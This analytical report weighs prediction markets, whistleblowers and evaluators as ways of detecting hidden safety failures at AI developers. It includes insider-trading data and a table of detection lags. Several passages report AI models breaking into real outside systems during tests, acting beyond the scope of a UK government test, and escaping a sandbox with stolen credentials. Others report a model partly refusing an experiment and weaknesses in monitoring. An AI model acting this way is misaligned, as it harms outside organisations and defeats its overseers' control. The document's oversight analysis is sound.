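Anyone can search Polymarket's public trading records for suspicious patterns. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market on five signals:

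- how large the bet was compared with other people's
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
- how one-sided the trader's position was

The screen flagged 210,718 pairings, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. Mitts and Ofir consider the profit figure a lower bound because they left out sales and positions under $500, and because careful insiders keep their bets small. They acknowledge that they can't tell what any trader knew, and a profitable bet may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere.

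Other evidence suggests that many flagged traders had no inside information. Profitability is one of the five signals used for flagging, so the method itself partly explains the high win rate. About 63,000 of the flagged pairings lost, which shouldn't often happen to people who already know the result. The nearly 50,000 wallets in the study averaged more than four flagged pairings each, and few people have inside knowledge of four separate events. The average unusual profit was only about $680.

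False positives are hard to avoid when insiders are rare. Suppose one bet in 1,000 comes from an insider, and a screen catches 70% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of all other bets. Out of 100,000 bets, it would flag 70 by insiders and 999 by everyone else, so a flagged bet would have only about a 7% chance of coming from an insider.

A second approach is to examine whole accounts. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, summarises work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who tested whether each of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts had done better than it would have by choosing the direction of its bets at random. About 3% of accounts caused most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information, about one in 28 of that group. Most of the others were presumably just good at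 forecasting.

The two estimates don't directly conflict, because one counts accounts and the other counts pairings. But the 1,950 accounts would need over 100 flagged pairings each to make up Mitts and Ofir's total. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how many insiders trade, although a test that requires a long run of good results could miss an insider who opens a wallet and bets only once.

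Nechepurenko's own method asks how much of a price's journey to the final answer took place before the public news:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{p_{\text{just before the news}}-p_{\text{at opening}}}{\text{outcome}-p_{\text{at opening}}}$$

A contract that opens at 20%, reaches 60% just before the announcement and resolves yes has a leakage score of 0.5, because half of its rise to 100% came before the news. This is close to what an outside observer would want to measure, but it can rarely be calculated reliably. Of 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders might trade, only 88 gave a usable score, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news.

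The method also did badly on 32 markets with publicly documented suspicions of insider trading. It could score only one, on the approval of a Bitcoin fund, and found almost no leakage there. Another 14 were worded too ambiguously to tell when the event had happened. A contract on whether a chief executive has been "pushed out" would have the same problem.

### What leaked, and what didn't

Here are the known cases at AI developers and in the wider AI field. The strength of the evidence varies a lot.

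| Case | What the bettors may have known | Evidence of inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction statement, May 2023 | That it was coming, and later the date | Traders admitted it |
| Altman's position, November 2023 | Unclear; the flagged betting followed his removal | Trading pattern |
| OpenAI's browser, 2025 | The launch date | Trading pattern |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | The release date | Trading pattern |
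| Google's top searches, 2025 | The rankings | Criminal charges, not yet tried |
| Dismissed OpenAI employee, reported in February 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI's internal investigation |

The flagged bet on Altman comes closest to a bet on a boardroom secret at an AI developer. VCPost dates it after his removal, so at best it reflected knowledge of the negotiations and could not have warned of the firing. The trades before Nvidia reinstated Huang in November 2026 may be a better example, but nobody has shown that those traders had inside information either. OpenAI has not said what its former employee bet on, so that case can't confidently be counted as a bet on a launch.

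There are good reasons to expect this pattern. One is the number of people who know. Engineers, marketing staff and outside partners may all learn a launch date. Suppose 1,000 people know it and each has a one in 500 chance of betting on it. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.002)^{1000}\approx 86\%.$$

The same formula gives 2% for a boardroom plan known to ten people. The individual odds are a guess, and probably too high for the directors, because investigators would have only ten people to question.

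Small groups do sometimes seem to leak information. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a few small bets that correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). Mitts and Ofir describe an account that started buying contracts on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke in February 2026, when the price implied a 17% chance. The account made about $553,000. Even military secrecy is evidently not enough to stop people from betting, but an hour's notice would be of little use to anyone overseeing an AI developer.

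The lack of a suitable contract is a bigger problem for safety failures than for model releases. Exchanges routinely list contracts on the next model's release date, but not on a skipped safety review that no outsider suspects.

Even with such a contract, an insider could know the truth and still lose money. The contract would pay out only if credible evidence emerged before the deadline, and a skipped review, unlike a launch, may stay hidden for years. Suppose an employee is certain that the review was skipped but sees only a 3% chance of that becoming public within the year. She would expect to lose money on a contract priced at 5 cents. She could improve her odds by exposing the failure herself, but that would be whistleblowing, which doesn't require a market.

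She could use an existing contract instead. If she knew a model had failed a serious safety test, she might bet against its release by the end of the month. Other traders would see the price fall but wouldn't know whether the cause was a safety problem, a chip shortage or a change in marketing plans. If the company released the model anyway, she would lose her bet, even though that is when outsiders would most need to know about the failed test.

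### Should exchanges let insiders bet?

Hanson thinks insiders should trade in prediction markets, because markets exist to inform decisions and insiders make prices more accurate. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg. He accepts that organisations may use contracts with their staff to protect secrets, but he objects to a general legal duty on everyone else to help. Society lets journalists look for information that organisations want to hide, and he sees no principled reason to treat traders differently. As a test, he suggests that any law barring government employees from prediction markets should also bar them from talking to reporters.

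The comparison with journalism is weaker than it looks. A reporter publishes what her source told her, usually with context, and her readers can ask for evidence. A bettor makes more money by staying quiet, as the extinction-statement market showed. Hanson's argument also depends on the information being useful. Early evidence of a broken safety commitment could matter a great deal, but the public gained very little from learning OpenAI's browser launch date a day early, and nearly all the known bets were of that kind.

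*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* argues that prediction markets benefit society mainly through the prices they produce, so regulators should protect informed trading but exclude contracts that tempt people to influence the outcome. On that reasoning, a contract on a security breach at an AI developer would be a poor candidate for listing, since an employee could bet on a breach and then cause one. A contract on a chief executive's exit raises a milder version of the problem, because directors can bring about the exit.

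One objection to insider betting is that it harms the employer. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, and a company that expects leaks may tell fewer of its own people what is going on, perhaps including those who check its safety work. Other traders also lose money, and Mitts and Ofir describe the $143 million as a transfer from ordinary participants to people with secret information. Hanson replies that traders who can't tell who is at a disadvantage should assume they are, and stay out of the market.

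If enough ordinary traders take that advice, prices could become less accurate. Suppose a contract has a 10% chance of paying $1. Three traders in ten know the answer and buy only when it is yes, while the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer would have to charge buyers about 17 cents to break even. Many people with useful but imperfect opinions would not trade at that price, so prices would not reflect what they know.

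The exchanges used to be more relaxed about insider trading. In 2025 Polymarket's Shayne Coplan called it "cool" that his exchange gave people a financial incentive to reveal information, according to Gizmodo. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the result. Kalshi also bans insider trading, and that month it announced technology to block politicians and athletes from certain markets in advance. Both exchanges now bar people from trading contracts tied to their employers, according to Roytburg.

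Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Google case gives his claim some support. But catching an insider after the contract has paid out only enforces the rules. It doesn't help outsiders learn what the insider knew any sooner.

US law is still unsettled. The CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator, has an anti-fraud rule that covers people who misuse information they had a duty to keep confidential. Mitts and Ofir write that trading on lawfully obtained information without deceiving anybody remains legal. An outsider who guesses a launch date from job adverts is therefore probably safe, while an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement is not. Akin's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* advises private as well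 as listed companies to review their policies.

The CFTC's case against Spagnuolo treats Polymarket contracts as "swaps", a kind of derivative the agency regulates, because they pay out on events with possible economic consequences (FindKnowDo's *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts* explains the theory). Another case also raises the question of whether such contracts are swaps. Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke, a US soldier, of using classified plans to bet $33,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and of cashing out roughly $400,000. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he is due to stand trial soon in New York and that the court has left the swaps question for the trial.

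Congress is also considering a bill, but it covers federal officials and congressional staff, not employees of AI developers. A new CFTC rule may matter more to those employees. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to report under the stricter system used for futures and collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This will make it harder for an employee who opens a new account the night before a launch to stay anonymous on a regulated exchange.

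## How long did safety-relevant events stay hidden, and who revealed them?

Known safety-relevant events inside AI developers typically stayed hidden for about a year, and some for a year and a half. Former staff and leaks exposed most of OpenAI's, while Anthropic disclosed several of its own. None is known to have surfaced first on a prediction market. One commentator came close to revealing one first, but he had found only half of the story.

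The table lists the best-documented cases. Some starting dates are approximate, and there is no exact date on which a company quietly fails to keep a promise.

| Event | Date | First credible public report | Detection lag | Channel | Had outsiders raised it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT without telling its board | 30 November 2022 | 28 May 2024 | 18 months | Former director | None known |
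| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India without safety-board approval | Late 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 months | Former employee | The test, but not the missing approval |
| A hacker gets into OpenAI's internal messaging | Early 2023 | July 2024 | At least 14 months | Leak | A former employee had hinted at it |
| OpenAI's exit terms threaten the equity of staff who criticise it | April 2023 or earlier | May 2024 | At least 13 months | Former employees, leaked documents | A former employee had mentioned giving up equity |
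| OpenAI withholds computing power promised to Superalignment | From July 2023 | May 2024 | Up to 10 months | Former employee, leak | None known |
| Altman allegedly misstates whether GPT-4 Turbo needs a safety review (disputed) | By November 2023 | March 2025 | About 17 months | Leak, then a lawsuit | None known |
| OpenAI squeezes the safety tests of GPT-4o | May 2024 | July 2024 | 2 months | Leak | None known |
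| DeepSeek leaves a database of chats open | January 2025 | 29 January 2025 | About 3 weeks | Outside researchers | None known |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | 25 March 2025 | 3 April 2025 | 9 days | Journalists | Not applicable |
| xAI misses its deadline for a safety policy | 10 May 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 3 days | Watchdog group | Not applicable |
| Anthropic runs contractors' traffic without its biological-weapons filters | 2025 | 14 August 2026 | At least 11 months | Company disclosure | None known |
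| A Claude model breaks into a real outside system during a test | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | About 8 months | Company disclosure | Similar cases were already public |
| Claude Mythos 5 goes beyond its instructions in a UK government test | Mid-2026 | 4 August 2026 | Probably under 4 months | Outside evaluator | None known |

Nine of these events, not counting the disputed case, happened in private, and their median lag is about a year. The Google, xAI and DeepSeek cases came out within days or weeks because outsiders could see them. TechCrunch noticed that Google had released a model without the usual safety report. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI had missed the three-month deadline it set in February 2025 for finishing its safety policy. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database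 containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet, with entries going back to 6 January.

A published deadline is especially useful to outsiders because anyone can check whether it was met. Most safety commitments are much vaguer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't usually make structured safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. If it's unclear what would count as a breach, nobody can say when one happened.

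### Eight weeks in 2024

Six of the seven OpenAI cases became public between 17 May and 12 July 2024, although the events were spread over about a year and a half. The lags therefore depended more on when people became willing to talk than on the events themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, had resigned in mid-May, and several of the revelations followed from the attention their departure drew, so the six cases are far from independent measurements of how quickly hidden events become public.

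One of the six events also helps explain why the others took so long to become public. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity away. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

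Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had refused to sign the terms and had said publicly that he expected to lose his equity. In June he told the *New York Times* about Microsoft's test in India. This is only one case, but it suggests the terms may have kept a lot from the public, since most people who leave a company wouldn't give up that much money to be free to criticize it.

#### The India test

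Outsiders had known about the test itself for more than a year. In early 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in the West, Gary Marcus pointed to signs that the company had already tested it in India. Al-Sibai reported his finding in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* and dated the test to the end of 2022. According to Semafor, a Microsoft manager had claimed that nobody complained about the early versions, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The company told the outlet that its Indian tests had started in late 2020 with earlier models.

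Marcus could not have known that Microsoft had run the test in India without the joint safety board's approval. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. McCauley heard about it only informally, after a board meeting. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

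Outsiders noticed the chatbot's strange behaviour within about three months, but took 18 months to learn of the missing approval. Anyone who sees a product behave oddly can complain about it, but finding out whether the company broke its own rules usually requires a witness.

#### The intrusion and the pledge

A hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Executives told staff and the board that spring. They decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no link to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported it in July 2024, a few weeks after a former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had alluded to a security incident on a podcast. The staff had by then kept the secret for more than a year,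 which is some evidence against the idea that secrets leak in proportion to how many people know them.

It is harder to say when OpenAI broke its Superalignment pledge, because the pledge allowed for slow delivery. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. It could have provided 5% a year, or most of it in the fourth year, without breaking the letter of the promise. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Four days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never got close to its share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so in practice it could no longer keep the promise.

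It is also debatable whether the GPT-4o case counts as a failure. Employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. An OpenAI representative, quoted in the Sun Journal's version of the story, agreed that the timing was tight but said the testing team had the full support of top executives. He said OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The story may have come out quickly partly because reporters were calling former OpenAI staff all that summer.

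The disputed claim about GPT-4 Turbo took longer to become public. Three directors had it in writing, in Sutskever's memo, in the autumn of 2023. Toner complained publicly about safety information in May 2024, but only in general terms (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*). The *Wall Street Journal* described the GPT-4 Turbo episode in March 2025.

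### Problems the company had not noticed

A detection lag has two parts:

$$\text{detection lag}=\text{time until someone inside notices}+\text{time until the public learns}$$

At OpenAI, nearly all of the known delay was in the second part, when somebody inside knew about the intrusion, the exit terms and the missing computing power but the public did not. Better protection for whistleblowers or, in principle, a market with informed traders could have shortened those delays. Neither can do much to shorten the first part, when nobody has found the problem yet and employees have nothing to leak or bet on.

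Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revealed that conversations from contractors who rate the company's models had not gone through the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the conversations were exempt because they were flagged as internal use. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. It lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). There is no sign that anybody used the gap to work on a weapon, and Mowshowitz is more worried that similar gaps may exist.

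On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers in three incidents during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the outside firm's tests were connected to the real internet because of a setup mistake. (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the announcement in June, but Anthropic's own date is more reliable.)

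Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth incident. In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. Staff discovered it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models. The batch included a record of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

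The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, but Anthropic published it only a few weeks after finding it. METR didn't find the incident, and Anthropic might have missed it too if it hadn't had to prepare files for somebody else. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after separate events at OpenAI, and he questions the company's argument that it would notice if its models were misbehaving.

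Anthropic's detection of other errors has been uneven. When Claude partly refused to help with an experiment on misaligned models, staff found out within three days by reading its notebook. But Anthropic has repeatedly underestimated how often its training process exposed a model's written reasoning to the system that scores its answers. People read that reasoning to check on the model, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out. Its August estimates of the affected share of training episodes ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The company acknowledged that it had found more sources of the problem after thinking it had removed nearly all of them.

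The first public account of an event may also need correcting. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the activist Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for telling Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security but also names two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A detection lag measured to 30 July would miss this change.

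The UK test is the only case in the table that an outside evaluator both found and published. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The model's predecessor came out in April, so the institute probably took less than four months to find and report the problem. But the institute was running the test itself, and it would have been very unlikely to see the same behaviour if it had happened inside Anthropic.

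### What evaluators saw that the public did not

Outsiders can rarely check what a company has left out of its published safety evidence. METR has done so several times, and what it learned did not always make the company look better.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the internal version of the August report for METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's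 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is a rare direct comparison of what outsiders could see with what the company knew, and the public had too favorable a view of monitoring. But it is only one comparison, from a fairly light review that relied entirely on the internal report and came before Anthropic gave some METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

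A company that can choose what to publish has an obvious reason to leave out embarrassing examples, but it may also need to protect its security or commercial secrets. The missing evidence therefore probably reflects somewhat worse on the company than the published evidence does, though it isn't necessarily damning. How much worse depends on how freely the company could choose.

METR's work on AI that speeds up AI research shows the same difficulty. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning, and said in August that its models had not reached that point, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If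 they had, the public learned of the possibility nearly four months later. Outsiders also knew little about one of those models. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had disclosed in its August document that staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe roughly what they covered, but readers have to take its word for what the redacted evidence contains.

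Outside evidence can also support a company's conclusion better than the company's own report does. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which had concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The report's evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report did not support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The absence of such reports is decent evidence when thousands of outsiders use a model, but it would be poor evidence about a model that only employees can use.

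In October 2026, METR reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Events that are still hidden

Nobody can put an event in the table until somebody has revealed it, so the true lags are longer than the known ones. The bias can be large. Suppose safety-relevant events have happened at a steady rate for $W=4$ years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's launch. Suppose also that each hidden event is equally likely to surface in any month, with an average lag of $m=2$ years. The share that has become public by the end is

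$$1-\frac{m}{W}\left(1-e^{-W/m}\right)\approx 57\%.$$

The other 43% are still hidden. The events that have surfaced mostly did so quickly, so their average lag is only about 11 months, less than half the true average. Real events don't follow such a simple rule, and some will never come out, which would make the underestimate worse.

The same effect makes recent years look better than they were. The table's lags for 2026 events are all under nine months, while most of those for 2022 and 2023 are over a year. Some of the improvement may be real, because Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and outside evaluators have more access. But an event from January 2026 cannot yet have a lag of more than eleven months, and one that takes two years to surface won't appear in the table until 2028.

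The table also doesn't show which developer has the most to hide. OpenAI has seven rows largely because it went through a boardroom fight, a wave of resignations and a lawsuit that put its executives under oath. Anthropic has two self-reported rows because it chose to publish those events. Mowshowitz was reassured by how much Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, provided it was not leaving out the worst. A developer may have no rows because it is careful, or because loyal staff and good lawyers have kept its incidents private.

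### Comparison with corporate fraud

Economists have studied hidden misconduct at ordinary companies for much longer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, exposed fewer, at 10% and about 7%, although catching fraud is part of their job.

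Former staff and leaks account for more than half of the rows in the AI table, a far larger share than employees had in that study. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a study may credit a newspaper with a story that an employee leaked. The difference still makes sense, because few outsiders have had a legal right to inspect AI developers, so insiders were often the only people who could have known about the events.

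Money made a clear difference to whether employees spoke up. In health care, where US law often lets a whistleblower keep part of what the government recovers from a fraudster, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Employees had good reason to want compensation, since 82% of those whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. OpenAI's exit terms discouraged speaking up, because a former employee who did so could lose money.

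How much fraud does nobody catch? In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors and suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. Let $f$ be the share of companies committing fraud, which the authors argue was about the same for Andersen's clients as for other firms. Let $d$ be the normal chance of detection and $d_A$ the chance under the extra scrutiny. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other firms by the rate at Andersen's clients gives

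$$\frac{f\,d}{f\,d_A}=\frac{d}{d_A}\ge d,$$

because $d_A$ cannot be more than 1. The ratio came out at about one third, so in normal times at most about one fraud in three comes to light. The authors estimate that around 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

No similar estimate exists for AI developers. The scrutiny of OpenAI after 2023 looks a little like the Andersen episode because people looked harder and found more, but there is no comparable group of developers that escaped it. Anthropic's searches come closer to providing an estimate, though only for break-ins. The first search found three and the second, much wider one found four, which suggests that the first caught about three quarters of them. But Anthropic ran both searches, and searching transcripts would not reveal a broken promise or a misleading remark to a director.

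Short sellers also look for trouble inside companies. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less after bad news. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that unusual short selling rose steadily during the 19 months before the public learned that a company had misstated its accounts. It rose more when the misconduct was serious, and the misconduct tended to be discovered sooner when there was more short selling. People hope to get this kind of early warning from prediction markets. Here it came from traders who could make a great deal of money by doing expensive research.

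The comparison fails for AI developers mainly because most have had no listed shares. Nobody could short OpenAI in 2023, and no trader with a few thousand dollars at stake on Polymarket would have paid for months of investigation. Private companies also don't have to publish the regular audited accounts that short sellers check for inconsistencies. This is starting to change. In October 2026 Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the SEC before selling shares to the public.

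Listing an AI company's shares would help most to reveal events that cost investors money. Fraud usually does, because false accounts eventually lead to losses, and the law defines it fairly clearly. A skipped safety review may break no law and cost investors nothing if the model turns out to be harmless. Google's parent company has been listed since 2004, but nobody can short Google DeepMind on its own. A missed safety test there might be important without moving the parent's share price, so a short seller who discovered it would have no way to profit.

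## How much weight should outside signals carry in overseeing AI developers?

A sudden jump in a market price is a reason to ask an AI developer questions, but a steady price is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Reports from staff and evaluators inside the company deserve much more weight, though the company has some control over whether those people report what they know.

### A worked example

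The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance of a serious hidden event inside a developer. The price of a related contract jumps in 5% of the months with such an event, because somebody who knows about it trades or talks. It also jumps in 2% of the months without one, because of a rumour or a careless bet in a thin market. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a hidden event after a jump:

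$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{jump})=\frac{0.01\times 0.05}{0.01\times 0.05+0.99\times 0.02}\approx 2.5\%$$

After a calm month, it is

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{calm})=\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.01\times 0.95+0.99\times 0.98}\approx 0.97\%.$$

A jump in the market price makes a hidden event about two and a half times as likely, but there are about 40 false alarms for every real one. A calm month barely changes the estimate, because the market would stay calm through 95% of hidden events. Even twelve calm months would lower the odds of an event hidden all year by only 31%, assuming each month's price is independent evidence.

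The table shows what happens when the two assumed rates change and the 1% stays the same.

| Jumps in months with an event | Jumps in months without one | Chance of an event after a jump | Chance after a calm month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.97% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 34% | 0.95% |
| 80% | 2% | 29% | 0.21% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 89% | 0.20% |

Cutting false alarms makes a jump worth investigating, but it makes a calm month almost no more reassuring. Calm is reassuring only if the market catches a large share of the events. For a calm month to halve the original 1% chance of a hidden event, the market would have to jump in about half of the months with one.

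Nobody has measured either rate for an AI developer. The events with known detection lags all came out through channels other than markets, which suggests that markets detect few of them. However, hardly any of those events had a contract whose price could have jumped.

A weak signal can still be useful if following it up is cheap. Suppose a regulator's enquiry costs $20,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm if there were a hidden event. The enquiry is worth making once the chance of such an event passes 2%, which it does after a jump in the signal but not in an ordinary month. A $500,000 audit with the same benefit would be worth doing only if the chance were above 50%.

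### Could better markets fix this?

Supporters of prediction markets can fairly reply that nobody has tried one built for oversight. The real-money contracts on Altman opened only after the board had fired him. A standing contract for each large developer, renewed monthly, would already be open when trouble started. It could cover an event such as the dismissal of the developer's chief executive.

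These contracts would be cheap to sponsor. Under the market scoring rule, a sponsor who opens trading at a price of $p_0$ can lose at most

$$b\,\ln\frac{1}{p_0}\ \text{if the event happens,}\qquad b\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p_0}\ \text{if it does not,}$$

where $b$ again measures liquidity. With $b$ at $5,000 and an opening price of 2 cents, the limits are about $19,560 and $100. If 2% is the right figure, the average loss is at most about $490 per contract, or roughly $59,000 a year for monthly contracts on ten developers. The sponsor would get a price for every quiet month, and after a few years somebody could replace the invented false-alarm rate with a measured one. Measuring how many real events the market catches would take much longer, because serious events are rare and some never come out.

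The big exchanges now bar employees from trading on their own employers, so money alone won't attract people with inside knowledge. Prices on a standing contract would therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people who read the news.

Robin Hanson, the economist who wants insiders to trade, has also long proposed a pair of markets to advise a board on whether to dismiss its chief executive. People would trade the company's shares in both, but the exchange would cancel the trades in one market unless the chief executive left by a set date, and the trades in the other unless she stayed. If the shares were worth more in the market where she left, the board would learn that investors thought the company was better off without her. Directors, who are often the chief executive's friends, would find a public price harder to ignore than a private complaint.

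Comparing what a company's shares would be worth if its chief executive were fired with what they would be worth if she stayed can mislead, because a dismissal can also be a sign of hidden trouble. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden scandal that would cut the share price from $100 to $50 whoever was in charge. The board would certainly fire the chief executive over the scandal, and otherwise has a 5% chance of firing her. About 69% of dismissals would then follow a scandal, so shares traded on condition that she is fired should sell for about $65.50, and those traded on condition that she stays for $100. A board might conclude from these prices that firing her would cut the company's value by a third, although in this example firing her has no effect on it.

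OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023, and its directors' duty was to its mission. Instead of the share price, a prediction market for such a board could forecast a measure of safety, such as the number of serious incidents reported over the next two years. But a more candid new CEO would report more incidents and so look worse on that measure.

### Reporters, watchdogs and published evidence

Journalists and watchdog groups have gotten results, including exposing OpenAI's exit terms and xAI's missed deadline. Reporters don't need a developer's permission to investigate, and the developer can't edit their stories. But they need a source or a public promise to check the company against, and a source may take a year or more to appear.

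Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that because companies' safety claims are so vague, evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Scientists outside the companies could then judge it for themselves. Like everyone else, these scientists would suffer in a catastrophe, but they would gain less than company staff from faster progress, so she expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company.

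Cotra also wants developers to learn from one another's safety work, which they rarely share in private. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment to avoid helping competitors. These positions are partly compatible, because a competitor that copies a good method of monitoring AI agents probably makes the world safer, while one that copies a faster way to train them may not. The difficulty is deciding which evidence belongs in which category, a decision the company currently makes.

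### What access inside the company supplies

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, holds that outside evaluators can do meaningful tests only with access like an employee's. Its main example is a break-in that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find information for a task. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all the places where it uses a model, or how staff respond to a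 warning. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking staff-like access to developers' systems and people, but the example supports it well.

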